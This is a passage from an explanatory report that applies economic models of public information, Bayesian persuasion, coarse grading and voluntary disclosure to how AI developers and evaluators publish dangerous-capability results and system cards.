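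Volatility can be good for welfare, because the average action should change when the facts change. For example, spending on defence should rise if models become more dangerous. Ui finds that when volatility has a large enough positive weight in welfare relative to dispersion, a policymaker who knows what private research costs should publish as precisely as possible. With a smaller positive weight, the best policy is either full disclosure or none. Partial disclosure can be best only when volatility has a negative weight, as it might if a sudden shift by everyone at once would itself do damage.

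In the matching game, a more precise report can do harm if readers' wish to match others is strong enough. The table shows how strong it must be, depending on how quickly the cost of private research rises and whether welfare includes the money readers save.

| Private research | Harm possible, counting savings | Harm possible, ignoring savings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whatever the report | *r* above 0.5 | *r* above 0.5 |
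| Each extra unit of precision costs more, in proportion to the precision already bought | *r* above 0.75 | *r* above 0.25 |
| Each extra unit of precision costs the same | Never | Any *r* above 0 |

Only the readers keep the savings from skipping their own tests. A hospital that doesn't test a model itself saves money, for example, while patients and other outsiders get only the less accurate decision. Because much of the possible harm falls on outsiders, the right-hand column is probably the better guide for a report on dangerous capabilities.

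A developer or regulator rarely knows how costly it is for readers to do their own research. Ui also considers a cautious policymaker who picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all cost functions in which each extra unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before. The worst case is a constant cost per unit. In the matching game, more precise public information always improves the worst-case result, so full disclosure is the safe policy, even though some increases in precision could do harm under other cost functions. More generally, full disclosure is the safe policy whenever volatility has a positive weight.

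The same holds for firms that sell similar products and try to avoid all expanding at once. More precise public information about demand can lower their total profit if extra output pushes prices down sharply. Publishing nothing can then be best for them if the policymaker knows their research costs. If not, full disclosure is again the safe choice. This could describe rival AI developers deciding how much capacity to build, but it leaves out what their customers gain from lower prices.

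These results assume that readers choose only how precise their private signal will be. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) also lets them choose what kind of signal to get, with effort proportional to how much the signal reduces their uncertainty. Readers who don't want to match each other again replace private information one for one. Readers who do want to match value shared information more and cut private information by more than the report adds, so a better report leaves them less informed in total. Harm then becomes possible at a lower *r* than when private information is fixed, the opposite of what the middle column of the table shows. Publishing nothing is still never best, because when public information is very poor, readers do too much private research and a slightly better report always helps.

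Crowding out matters most for customers and investors who would otherwise pay for tests or analysts, and much less for readers whose private information comes from work they do anyway. For example, a bank will keep records of attacks on its network however good system cards become, and a rival developer will still have to test its own models. Crowding out also matters little for most of the public, who do no research on AI models in the first place.

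### Fear of blame

Some readers have useful private information but are afraid to act on it. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) studies an official or professional who chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. This person has one signal that a court could check later, such as an expert's report, and another that it couldn't, such as their own experience. Some decision-makers want only good projects, while others want any project. If a project fails, the court uses the checkable signal to judge which kind of decision-maker chose it, and may punish them.

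An honest decision-maker should sometimes go ahead with a project when the checkable signal is bad but experience strongly favours it. As the checkable signal becomes more precise, projects pursued despite a bad signal fail more often, so going ahead carries a greater risk of punishment and honest decision-makers become more reluctant to use their experience. Kuvalekar and colleagues show that the harm from this reluctance can outweigh the benefit of the better signal, even when lawmakers set the maximum punishment as well as they can. Improving the uncheckable signal, which here is the decision-maker's experience, always helps.

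A court can easily check a published system card. A hospital manager whose staff have found a model safe in daily use might still reject it if its system card is worrying, because lawyers would cite the card if a patient were harmed. Regulators who approve a model against the published evidence face a similar risk to their careers. This reasoning doesn't apply to investors who risk only their own money, or to attackers, who don't expect to justify their choice of model to anyone.

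This mechanism can operate even when people don't want to match each other. Very precise private signals make harm from more public information more likely in the matching game, but they remove that harm here because a project's outcome then reveals whether the person who chose it was acting honestly.

### Lost insurance

Suppose two firms each have wealth of 100 and use different AI models. One of the models will cost its user 64, but nobody knows which. Each firm's utility is the square root of its wealth, so both dislike risk. If they agree in advance to share the loss, each ends up with 68 and a utility of 8.25.

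If a report identifies the dangerous model before the firms sign, the firm with the safe model has no reason to share. It keeps 100 and has a utility of 10, while the other firm is left with 36 and a utility of 6. Before the report comes out, each firm therefore has an expected utility of 8, the same as having 64 for certain. Average wealth is 68 with or without the report, so the only loss is the chance to insure, which was worth 4 to each firm. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer. Morris and Shin cite his 1971 paper as a case where public information does harm by removing insurance.

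The example assumes that the firms cannot act on the news. A fairly small practical benefit would reverse the result. If the warning lets the firm at risk avoid a tenth of its loss, expected utility without insurance rises to 8.26, slightly more than the firms would get from sharing the full loss. They would do better still if they signed the insurance contract before reading the report. Each would then have 71.2 and a utility of 8.44, provided that the insured firm still acts on the warning.

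The effect arises only when readers dislike risk, could have insured each other, and learn from the report which of them will lose. Customers of different developers meet these conditions, as do investors with shares in different developers. Banks do too, which is why the problem also comes up in debates about publishing stress tests. Customers who all use the same model fit less well, because a report that the model is dangerous is bad news for all of them and they had little to gain from pooling their losses. Defenders can usually repair something after a warning, so the practical benefit to them is likely to be larger than the lost insurance.

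### Following earlier readers

Customers often look at what other customers have chosen. In the basic model reviewed in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal about which it is and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone who is undecided tosses a coin.

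If the first two people both adopt, the third should too, even if their private signal is against it, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one signal. Others then can't infer the third person's signal from that choice, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position, which is called an information cascade. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the cascade that eventually forms is right only about 75% of the time. If people could see each other's signals, later people would almost always choose correctly.

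A public report can make this worse. Suppose that before anyone chooses, a developer publishes a report that is right 71% of the time. Because the report is slightly more reliable than a customer's own signal, every customer follows it even when their signal disagrees, and all of them are right 71% of the time. Without the report, the first two customers would have been right 70% of the time, the third 74%, and later ones about 75%. The report therefore helps the first two slightly but hurts the rest, so it lowers average welfare when the line of customers is long. A report that is right 80% of the time would have helped them all.

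The effect of a public report depends on its timing as well as its quality. Cascades rest on very little evidence, so a report no better than one private signal can break an existing cascade and lead people to use their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not simply follow senior ones. A regulator who consults outside experts about a model could likewise collect their estimates before showing them the developer's conclusion.

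Cascade theory applies to companies that make a visible yes-or-no choice about an AI model. It applies less well to investors, because they can vary how much they buy, and the amount, if others can see it, usually reveals something about an investor's private signal. Attackers mostly hide which models they use, so other attackers have little to copy.

Customers can also learn from an earlier customer's experience, but only if somebody goes first. Suppose eleven tolerant customers each put the chance of danger at 45% and decide in turn. The first uses the model, expecting to gain $0.1 million, and everyone then sees whether it was dangerous. The other ten use it only if it was safe, so their combined expected gain is $5.5 million. Now suppose that, before anyone decides, a report moves their estimate of the chance of danger to 35% or 55% with equal probability. At 35%, the group expects to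 gain $6.8 million. At 55%, nobody wants to go first, so nobody learns whether the model is dangerous and the gain is zero. The report therefore lowers the group's expected gain from $5.6 million to $3.4 million, leaving aside harm to outsiders.

Paying someone to go first would solve this problem. At 55%, the first customer expects to lose only $0.1 million, while the trial is worth $4.5 million to the others. But a payment can create a different problem if later customers see only that someone adopted the product, not how well it worked. In Lukyanov and Zolotarev's model, an early customer adopts after a good private signal, and a late customer treats the adoption as evidence that the product is good. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and the late customer imitates only if the product has at least a 60% chance of being good. Without rebates, an early adoption raises the late customer's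 estimate from 50% to 80%. If half of early customers qualify for a rebate large enough to make them adopt regardless of their signal, an adoption raises the estimate only to 60%. If more than half qualify, the late customer stops imitating.

Publishing exactly who qualified for the subsidy would give the late user the most information. Lukyanov and Zolotarev find that this is the best policy when late adoption benefits outsiders little. When it benefits them a lot, a government may do better to identify only some of the subsidised users, so that the remaining adoptions stay persuasive. This argument for withholding information applies to a defensive tool that protects other people's networks as well as the user's own, but not to a model that outside attackers could turn against the organisations that run it, because further adoption could spread the harm.

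## Scores, bands and pass/fail results: models of how coarse a report should be

In the models above, a report is a signal with a given precision. But the publisher also chooses whether to report a score, a band or a pass/fail result, and a developer has reason to choose the form that wins the most customers.

### Choosing the rule before the result

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the basic theory. A sender wants a receiver to take some action. Before anyone knows the result, the sender chooses a test and a rule for reporting it, and must then report truthfully. The receiver knows the reporting rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for them.

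In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Of all defendants, 30% are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A flagged defendant then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of the time. The judge knows all this and still has no reason to act differently, but is right 70% of the time, the same as when acquitting everyone.

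Bayes' rule places only one limit on the sender, which is that the reader's beliefs after the possible reports must average out to the reader's starting belief. A rule that reassures the reader in some cases must therefore worry them in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that some reporting rule can produce any set of beliefs with the right average, so the sender's best rule can be found from a graph of the sender's payoff against the reader's belief. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph traces the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. The string's height above the starting belief is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. The best rule produces the beliefs at which the string touches the graph on either side of the starting belief.

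Full disclosure is best for the sender if the payoff graph bends upwards everywhere, and silence is best if it bends downwards everywhere. When the reader has a yes-or-no choice, the graph has a step, and the sender often does best by disclosing only part of the information.

The theory assumes that a developer commits to what it will report before it sees the results. Medical journals require a similar commitment when they make researchers register a trial before enrolling patients, and a developer could commit by naming its test, threshold and publication date in advance. A developer that chooses what to publish after seeing the results is less persuasive, because readers take that choice into account. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never gains more without commitment than with it, so the calculations below give an upper limit on what a developer could gain by designing its reports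 to persuade.

### Two kinds of customer and one report

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A share *c* of customers is cautious and uses the model only if the chance of danger is 10% or less. The rest are tolerant and accept a chance of up to 40%. Nobody has private information, and the developer wants as many users as possible. If the developer publishes nothing, only the tolerant customers use the model, so adoption is 1 − *c*.

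The developer's payoff graph has three levels. Adoption is 1 when the chance of danger is at most 10%, 1 − *c* between 10% and 40%, and 0 above 40%. A straight line from the corner at 10% to the end of the graph at 100% falls from 1 to 0, and its height at 40% is 1 − 30/90, or two-thirds. The graph's corner at 40% has a height of 1 − *c*, so if *c* is below one-third, the corner is above the line and the string has to pass over it. If *c* is above one-third, the string runs straight from 10% to 100%.

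With *c* below one-third, the best rule therefore leaves beliefs at 10% or 40%. Let *w* be the chance of the reassuring report:

0.1*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.3, so *w* = 1/3

adoption = 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − *c*) = 1 − 2*c*/3

The developer can produce these beliefs by giving the reassuring report to three in seven safe models and one in nine dangerous ones. With *c* above one-third, beliefs end at 10% or 100%:

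0.1*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 0.3, so *w* = 7/9

Every safe model now gets the reassuring report, and so do 7 in 27 dangerous ones. All customers use the model if it gets that report and none do if it doesn't, so adoption is 7/9 for any value of *c*.

Suppose a customer who uses the model gets a payoff equal to their limit minus the chance of danger, and one who declines gets zero. If nothing is disclosed, a tolerant customer gets 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10. A report that moves the customer's estimate of the danger to either 10% or 40% gives 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0, which is also 0.10. One that moves it to either 10% or 100% gives 7/9 × 0.3, or about 0.23. Full disclosure gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

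| Rule | Beliefs afterwards | Adoption if *c* is 20% | Adoption if *c* is 50% | Tolerant payoff | Cautious payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30% | 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Weak reassurance | 10% or 40% | 87% | 67% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Strong warning | 10% or 100% | 78% | 78% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0% or 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Cautious customers gain nothing from either of the developer's preferred rules, because the reassuring report only just brings the risk down to the most they will accept. Tolerant customers gain only when there are enough cautious ones, because the developer must then offer a report good enough to win the cautious over, and the tolerant benefit from the warning that comes with it. When there are few cautious customers, the developer would rather tell the tolerant ones nothing than risk alarming them.

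For outsiders whom a dangerous model could harm, the developer's rule can be worse than silence. If *c* is 20%, the expected share of customers using a dangerous model rises from 24% under silence to about 25% under the rule. If *c* is 50%, the share falls from 15% to 8%. If *c* is 90%, it rises from 3% to 8%, because a large group of customers who would otherwise have stayed away use the model after seeing the report.

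These calculations assume that the developer shares its customers' starting belief. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies senders and receivers who start with different beliefs. Suppose that *c* is 20% and the developer privately puts the chance of danger at only 5%, while customers still put it at 30%. The developer now expects adoption of 88% from the weak reassurance and 96% from the rule with the strong warning, so it prefers the more informative rule. A developer that is more confident than its customers expects good news, so it expects to lose little by promising to publish bad news clearly.

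### Readers with evidence of their own

A bank that has tried a model on its own systems will react to a report differently from a bank that hasn't, and the developer can't tell which banks have tried it. Kolotilin (2011), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, describes the resulting trade-off between quantity and quality. If the developer issues favourable reports often, each persuades fewer readers.

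In his simplest example, a product has a 20% chance of being good, and a user gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. The reader also has a private signal that is right with some known probability. When that probability is 70%, the sender's best rule is to pass every good product and about 11% of bad ones, which is strict enough to persuade even a reader whose own signal was unfavourable. The reader's expected gain is 0.11. When the probability is 75%, persuading pessimistic readers would require such a strict rule that the sender does better by aiming only at readers with a favourable signal. The sender then passes 75% of bad products, and the reader's expected gain falls to zero despite the better private signal.

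The reversal comes when the private signal is right about 71% of the time. Kolotilin notes that it doesn't occur if the reader's signal is public. For AI, that would favour customers who publish their own trials of a model over those who keep them secret, although each would have to weigh that advantage against giving its findings to competitors.

Kolotilin also considers readers whose private limits are unrelated to the product's quality. The effect of a reporting rule then depends on how those limits are spread. If they are spread evenly, every rule gives the same expected adoption, because the readers gained through reassurance equal those lost through the same amount of alarm. A developer gains from coarse reports when limits bunch together, as they might if many organisations copied one official safety standard. It would then want to report models well inside the standard together with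 some outside it, so that the group's average only just meets the standard.

When quality has more than two levels, the sender's best rule can look odd. Guo and Shmaya (2017), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, give the example of an economic theorist who wants the department chair to hire a candidate. The candidate's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the chair gains from hiring only if it is above 0.75. If the chair knows nothing else, the theorist should report only whether quality is above 0.5, because the average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, just enough to justify hiring.

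Now suppose the chair has a private impression, which is more likely to be good when the candidate is good. Guo and Shmaya prove that the theorist's best rule has nested intervals. Solving their example gives a "solid" label for quality between about 0.66 and 0.88, and a "creative but risky" label for quality between about 0.45 and 0.66 or above 0.88. The chair hires a "solid" candidate whatever the private impression, but hires a "creative but risky" one only if the impression is good. Under this rule the chair hires 45% of the time, compared with 37.5% under a single label strong enough to persuade the chair whatever the impression, and about 41% under one aimed only at a chair with a good impression.

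The best candidates share a label with mediocre ones because the two kinds of chair disagree most about the extremes. Pessimists think outstanding quality is unlikely, so including it in the "solid" label would do little to win them over. Optimists think poor quality is unlikely, so including some of it in the "risky" label does little to put them off. Applied to AI, this rule would give middling models a flat endorsement and give both very safe and fairly dangerous models an ambiguous one. The rule would be hard to keep to, since a developer with an unusually safe model would want to say so.

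### Readers who look at the worst cases

A hospital or a regulator may care more about a model's rare severe failures than about its average performance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of such risk, is the average outcome across a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, analyzes how persuasion changes when the reader judges actions by CVaR.

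If a model can only be safe or dangerous, looking at the worst cases instead of the average moves the reader's limit, but the string drawing works as before. Suppose a user gains 1 from a safe model and loses 1 from a dangerous one. A reader who looks at the average of all cases accepts a chance of danger up to 50%, while one who looks only at the worst 20% accepts up to 10%, because at that point half of those cases are dangerous. The cautious customer could be a reader who looks at the worst 20% of cases, and the tolerant customer one who looks at the worst 80%.

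When there are more possibilities, a coarse label can drive away a reader whom detailed reports would have persuaded. Suppose a customer judges a model by its average outcome in the worst half of cases, and declines to use it if that average is below zero. One report describes a modest, harmless model with a guaranteed gain of 1. Another describes a powerful model with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 5. The worst-half average is 1 for the modest model and (0.2 × −5 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 4 for the powerful one, so the customer would use either.

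Suppose the publisher replaces both reports with a single "approved" label, and the two kinds of model are equally common. The customer now faces a 10% chance of losing 5, a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of gaining 10. The worst half of these outcomes consists of all the losses and most of the small gains, and averages (0.1 × −5 + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = −0.2. The customer therefore declines a model that they would have used after seeing either report. An organisation with a fixed rule about worst cases could easily end up in this position, though some would call it irrational.

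In ordinary persuasion theory, a sender can merge all reports that recommend the same action, which is why simple pass/fail labels work so well there. Chen finds that when readers judge risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the sender must separate reports that recommend the same action if different parts of the tail of bad outcomes decide the reader's judgement. A label would have to be something like "approved, where the main concern is rare data loss". The sender never needs more labels than the number of actions times the number of possible states of the world, so the report can still be far shorter than the full results. Chen also warns that a sender who knows readers' attitudes to risk could use that knowledge to hide unfavourable rare events.

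Much of the rest of the theory is clearest when the sender and reader care only about average quality. *Persuasion and Matching* describes the general case as far less well understood. Reports on dangerous capabilities often belong to the general case, because two models with the same average harm can differ greatly in their chance of causing a disaster.

### Readers who can check for themselves

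Making reports cheaper to check may not keep publishers honest or leave readers better informed. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* models readers who see a public report and then decide whether to pay to learn the truth. The publisher wants them to adopt its product, but has to pay to produce an informative report. Checking may give a reader who was about to adopt a reason to decline, or a reader who was about to decline a reason to adopt. In the second case, the publisher gains a customer without having to persuade them.

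Whether cheaper checks help depends on what the report costs. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being good, that readers adopt it if they think the chance is at least 50%, and that a wrong decision costs them 1. If reports cost the publisher nothing and checks are expensive, the publisher's best rule leaves readers believing that the chance is either 0% or 50%. Once the average check costs less than 0.375, the publisher does better by making its favourable reports harder to overturn. At an average cost of 0.25, a favourable report means a 71% chance that the model is good.

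If reports are costly enough, the effect reverses. In one such case, a fall in the average cost of a check from 0.42 to 0.25 leads the publisher to drop its report. The share of readers who check rises from 24% to 40%, but wrong decisions rise from 8% to 12%, because the extra checks don't make up for the lost report. Readers spend less on checks in total, but their average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.16, and the publisher is worse off too. The paper proves that the same can happen when readers' limits differ slightly, and that every type of reader then ends up worse informed.

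Developers already run many of their tests to satisfy their own policies, so publishing an extra page of results should cost them little, and the hopeful case seems to fit them better. The worrying case is more plausible for uplift trials, which are expensive. The model also assumes that a check reveals the whole truth, but customers can rarely establish whether an AI system would help somebody build a weapon, even if they can find out whether it suits their own work.

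Readers can make up for a missing report by sharing the results of their own checks. If each result has a fixed chance of reaching the whole audience, then as the audience grows, readers come close to knowing the truth with almost no effort, even though the publisher reveals nothing once the audience is large enough. This depends on findings reaching everyone, so a large customer's confidential check would not help other readers.

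### The case for coarse grades

A publisher can have good reasons to report coarsely even if it only wants readers to be well informed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants to minimise the average squared error in readers' estimates of it. Firms know their own quality and want readers to think well of them. They choose whether to apply for certification, which takes time and effort.

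Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and applying for certification costs 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a firm with quality 0.8 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from applying. It would also get 0.4 by staying out, because readers put the average quality of uncertified firms at 0.4, so only firms above 0.8 apply. More firms apply if the certifier instead publishes a pass/fail grade with the line at 0.5, because a middling firm that passes gets the same grade as the best firms.

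| Grading rule | Firms that apply | Readers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass, with exact scores for the top 20% | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that in their model some coarse rule always beats exact scores, and that the best rule is either pass/fail or a pass with exact scores at the top. If quality is evenly spread, pass/fail alone beats exact scores only when applying costs more than about 0.31.

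The argument assumes that firms can decline to be graded. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental and social labels in OECD countries. Only five of these gave exact or fine grades, whereas all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Similarly, an outside body that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model may have to offer a coarse verdict to get it. A tester that uses the public version needs no permission, so it doesn't have this reason to withhold its scores.

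Squared error also counts a mistake about an excellent product as heavily as an equally large mistake about a terrible one. With dangerous capabilities, accuracy matters most for the most dangerous models, but these rules group those models together as "uncertified" and give the most detail about the safest ones.

In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor attribute the coarseness of credit ratings to rating agencies' pursuit of revenue, but find that coarse ratings may still maximise the net benefit to society.

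Coarse bands may also lose little of what detailed reports can achieve. Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026), in *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, study an online platform that labels a seller's product before the seller sets a price. They assume the platform doesn't know buyers' tastes, so they judge each rule for labelling by its worst case. Five well-chosen percentile bands guarantee 91.71% of the revenue from the best possible rule, and five equal bands guarantee 83%. The well-chosen cut-offs are at about the 30th, 56th, 76th and 91st percentiles, so the bands get narrower towards the top. Fixed cut-offs on the quality scale itself can't guarantee more than half of the best rule's revenue, however many there are.

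The guarantee in that last result covers only sellers' revenue, not readers' welfare or harm to outsiders, so it doesn't count against fixed thresholds such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Percentile bands would also suit dangerous capabilities badly. If every new model were more dangerous than the last, the top band would still contain 9% of models, and a model could drop to a lower band without becoming any safer.

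### What a pass hides near the threshold

Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out that a safety seal doesn't reveal whether a product passed barely or by a wide margin. How much readers lose from this depends on their own limits. Suppose a careful evaluator rates a model's chance of danger at 5%, 20%, 35% or 90%, with each rating equally likely. The cautious and tolerant customers have the same limits as before, 10% and 40%, and the same payoffs.

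| Published result | Cautious payoff | Tolerant payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, line at 10% | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| Pass/fail, line at 40% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Three bands, lines at 10% and 40% | 0.0125 | 0.15 |
| Exact estimate | 0.0125 | 0.15 |

If the pass/fail line is set at a 10% chance of danger, tolerant customers can't tell a model with a 20% chance from one with a 90% chance, so they decline every model that fails. If the line is set at 40%, the average model that passes has a 20% chance of danger, so cautious customers decline even the safest models. Three bands serve both groups as well as the exact estimate does. Readers who face a yes-or-no choice and have no private information lose nothing when a report gives bands instead of exact estimates, as long as the edges of the bands match the readers' risk limits.

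Private information changes this because it changes the highest published estimate each reader will accept. Suppose a cautious bank has run its own trial and got a favourable result that is three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the evaluator publishes an estimate of 20%, the bank's estimate drops to about 8%, and it uses the model. If the evaluator publishes only the middle band, which averages 27.5%, the bank's estimate is about 11%, and it declines. Exact results are therefore most useful to readers who have their own evidence, such as defenders, large customers and rival developers.

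Measurement error adds to the problem. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model that gets 85 or more right counts as over the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 83% would score over the threshold about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 87% would score under it about a quarter of the time. The published results could put the weaker model over the threshold and the stronger one under it, and readers who saw only "over" and "under" would think the models quite different. A score with its margin of error would prevent that mistake and give a regulator some warning that the next model was likely to cross the threshold.

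Disclosing a coarse pass can even make the sender look bad. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, find that when readers have any private information, the weakest senders with good news have the most reason to boast about it, because stronger senders can count on readers to have heard other good things about them. Readers may therefore take a boast about an easy pass as a sign of weakness, and some senders will keep quiet about passing. If the standards are demanding enough or the grades fine enough, the only stable outcome is that everyone with good news discloses it.

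## What developers reveal by choice, and what a mandate changes

A developer that hasn't committed to a reporting rule decides whether to publish a model's test results after seeing them. It can withhold a bad result, but economists usually assume it can't falsify results, because an outsider could repeat the test or a court could punish a lie.

### How silence can unravel

Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that readers' suspicion can be enough to get every result published. Suppose each developer has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. Suppose also that publishing is free, everyone knows that every developer has a result, and each developer wants its model to look as safe as possible to readers.

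If all developers stayed silent, readers would put each model at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a result above 0.5 would then do better by publishing. Only results below 0.5 would remain hidden, so readers would lower their estimate of the silent developers to 0.25, and developers above 0.25 would want to publish too. The estimate would fall to 0.125, then lower still, until only a developer with a result of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Readers don't have to go through these rounds if they assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

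If this worked perfectly for AI, a regulator would have little to add. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) uses games of this kind to examine what role remains for laws and regulations, and the answer depends on which assumptions fail.

### Costs of publishing, and readers who don't notice silence

Publishing a result can mean paying for outside checks, giving rivals useful information or attracting lawsuits. Suppose these drawbacks together are as bad for a developer as losing 0.1 on the safety scale. The hidden results lie evenly between zero and the lowest published result, so readers rate silent developers at half that lowest result. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so its result minus 0.1 equals half its result, which puts the cut-off at 0.2. The worst fifth of developers therefore stay silent. In general, developers stay silent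 if their results are below twice the loss from publishing.

Readers rarely know what publishing would cost a particular developer. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model a cost that only the discloser knows. If half of developers have no cost and half have a cost of 0.2, the first group publishes all results above 0.14 and the second only those above 0.34. In total, 24% stay silent, compared with 20% when everyone has the average cost of 0.1. Developers with no cost still publish some quite bad results. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of bad news in company managers' earnings forecasts, which a single fixed cost can't explain. A worrying system card may therefore come from a developer with a low cost of publishing, and it doesn't prove that other developers have nothing worse to report.

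They also correct the common claim that any downside to publishing must lead to silence. If terrible results are common enough, the average silent developer looks so bad that those with merely poor results will publish despite the downside. This may apply to dangerous capabilities, since the worst outcomes are extreme. But publishing the most dangerous results probably also has the greatest downside, which makes silence more likely.

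Disclosure can increase when readers understand reports poorly. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models readers who receive each report with some error, so they may mistake a poor result for a better one. This gives a firm with a poor result more reason to publish, and if the cost of publishing is small, every firm does. Larger costs can produce two stable outcomes, and in one of them disclosure increases as the cost rises. By this reasoning, a long technical system card could appeal to a developer with weak results because few readers can tell how weak they are.

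Other readers don't notice that anything is missing. Suppose a share *n* of readers still estimates a silent developer's result at 0.5, while the rest draw the right conclusion, and the developer cares about the average estimate. The cut-off for publishing is then *n*/(1 + *n*). If *n* is 20%, developers with results below 0.17 don't publish, and those 20% of readers estimate the unpublished results at 0.5 when their true average is about 0.08. Professional investors are more likely than the public to know which results a card would normally contain, so the same omission will probably mislead the public more.

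### Doubt about whether a result exists

A developer that publishes nothing may have no results to publish. Dye's 1985 model includes this possibility, which prevents unravelling even when publishing is free and every reader reasons correctly, because a developer with a bad result can pretend it never ran the test.

Let *u* be the share of developers without a result and *x* the cut-off below which those with a result stay silent. Silent developers without a result have an average safety of 0.5, and those who are hiding one have an average of *x*/2. Readers can't tell them apart, so their estimate is

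estimate = [0.5*u* + (1 − *u*)*x* × *x*/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*x*]

A developer exactly at the cut-off gets the same estimate from silence as from publishing, so this estimate must equal *x*. Solving the equation gives

*x* = √*u* / (1 + √*u*)

| Developers with a result | Cut-off, and readers' estimate of silent developers | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
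| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

A customer who accepts any model with an estimated safety above 0.3 would use a silent developer's model if half of developers have results, but not if 90% do. In the first case, the customer would accept a silent developer's model with a true safety of 0.05 as readily as an untested one. Honest developers without a result are also worse off, because their models' true safety averages 0.5, but readers estimate it at 0.41 if half of developers have results and 0.24 if 90% do.

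Costs make the problem worse. If 90% of developers have results and publishing costs 0.1, the cut-off rises from 0.24 to 0.35.

When an AI developer publishes no result for a test, whether it can plausibly claim not to have run the test depends on which test it is. A large developer whose own policy requires a set of cyber tests can hardly claim to have skipped them. It could more plausibly claim that it never ran an expensive uplift trial or never retrained the model to remove its refusals. Publishing a list of the tests it ran would remove some of the doubt, even if some scores stayed confidential.

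*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that outside evaluators can lead a developer to disclose more or less, depending on whether concealment or disclosure is costly. When publishing costs money, a developer at the cut-off between publishing and staying silent knows that readers will think it worse than it is if it says nothing. But it expects an outside report to correct their mistake on average, so it has less reason to pay for its own. The outside report can even leave readers worse informed overall.

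Independent testing has the opposite effect when developers can be penalized for concealing results. A developer that risks a fine hides a result only if readers who don't see it would think better of the developer than they should. An outside report is likely to lower that opinion, so the developer gains less from hiding the result and publishes more. As an example of such a penalty, Kartik and colleagues cite the US road-safety regulator's $70 million fine on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Their results suggest that independent testing works better when combined with penalties for concealment than when publication is voluntary and expensive.

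### Tests that run in private

A developer can publish a true result while hiding others. Suppose a dangerous model passes a safety test 20% of the time by luck, a safe model passes 90% of the time, and a reader starts with a 50% chance of danger. A pass on a single run lowers that chance to 18%. But if the developer runs the test five times and publishes only a pass, a dangerous model will produce at least one pass 67% of the time, and a safe one almost always will. A reader who knew the test had been run five times, but saw only the pass, would put the chance of danger at 40%.

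*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies what happens when readers suspect that unfavorable results are being withheld. In the model, a sender publicly commits to a first test and reports its result. It can then run more tests in private and publish only the results it likes. Readers don't know how many more tests it can run.

In their example, adapted here to AI, a customer buys no licences if the chance that a model is good is below one-third, two if it is at least one-third but below two-thirds, and three if it is two-thirds or higher. Suppose the chance starts at one-half. If the developer could promise not to test further, its best first test would move the chance to one-third or two-thirds with equal probability, and sales would average 2.5 licences.

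However, a developer whose first test leaves the chance that the model is good at one-third could run a second test that settles the question, and publish the result only if the model is good. Sales would rise from two licences to three. Suppose the customer thinks half of developers can do this. If no second result appears, the customer lowers the chance from one-third to one-fifth and buys nothing, so even a developer that ran no second test loses the sale. It would have kept the sale only if its first test had left the chance at one-half, because silence would then have lowered it only to one-third.

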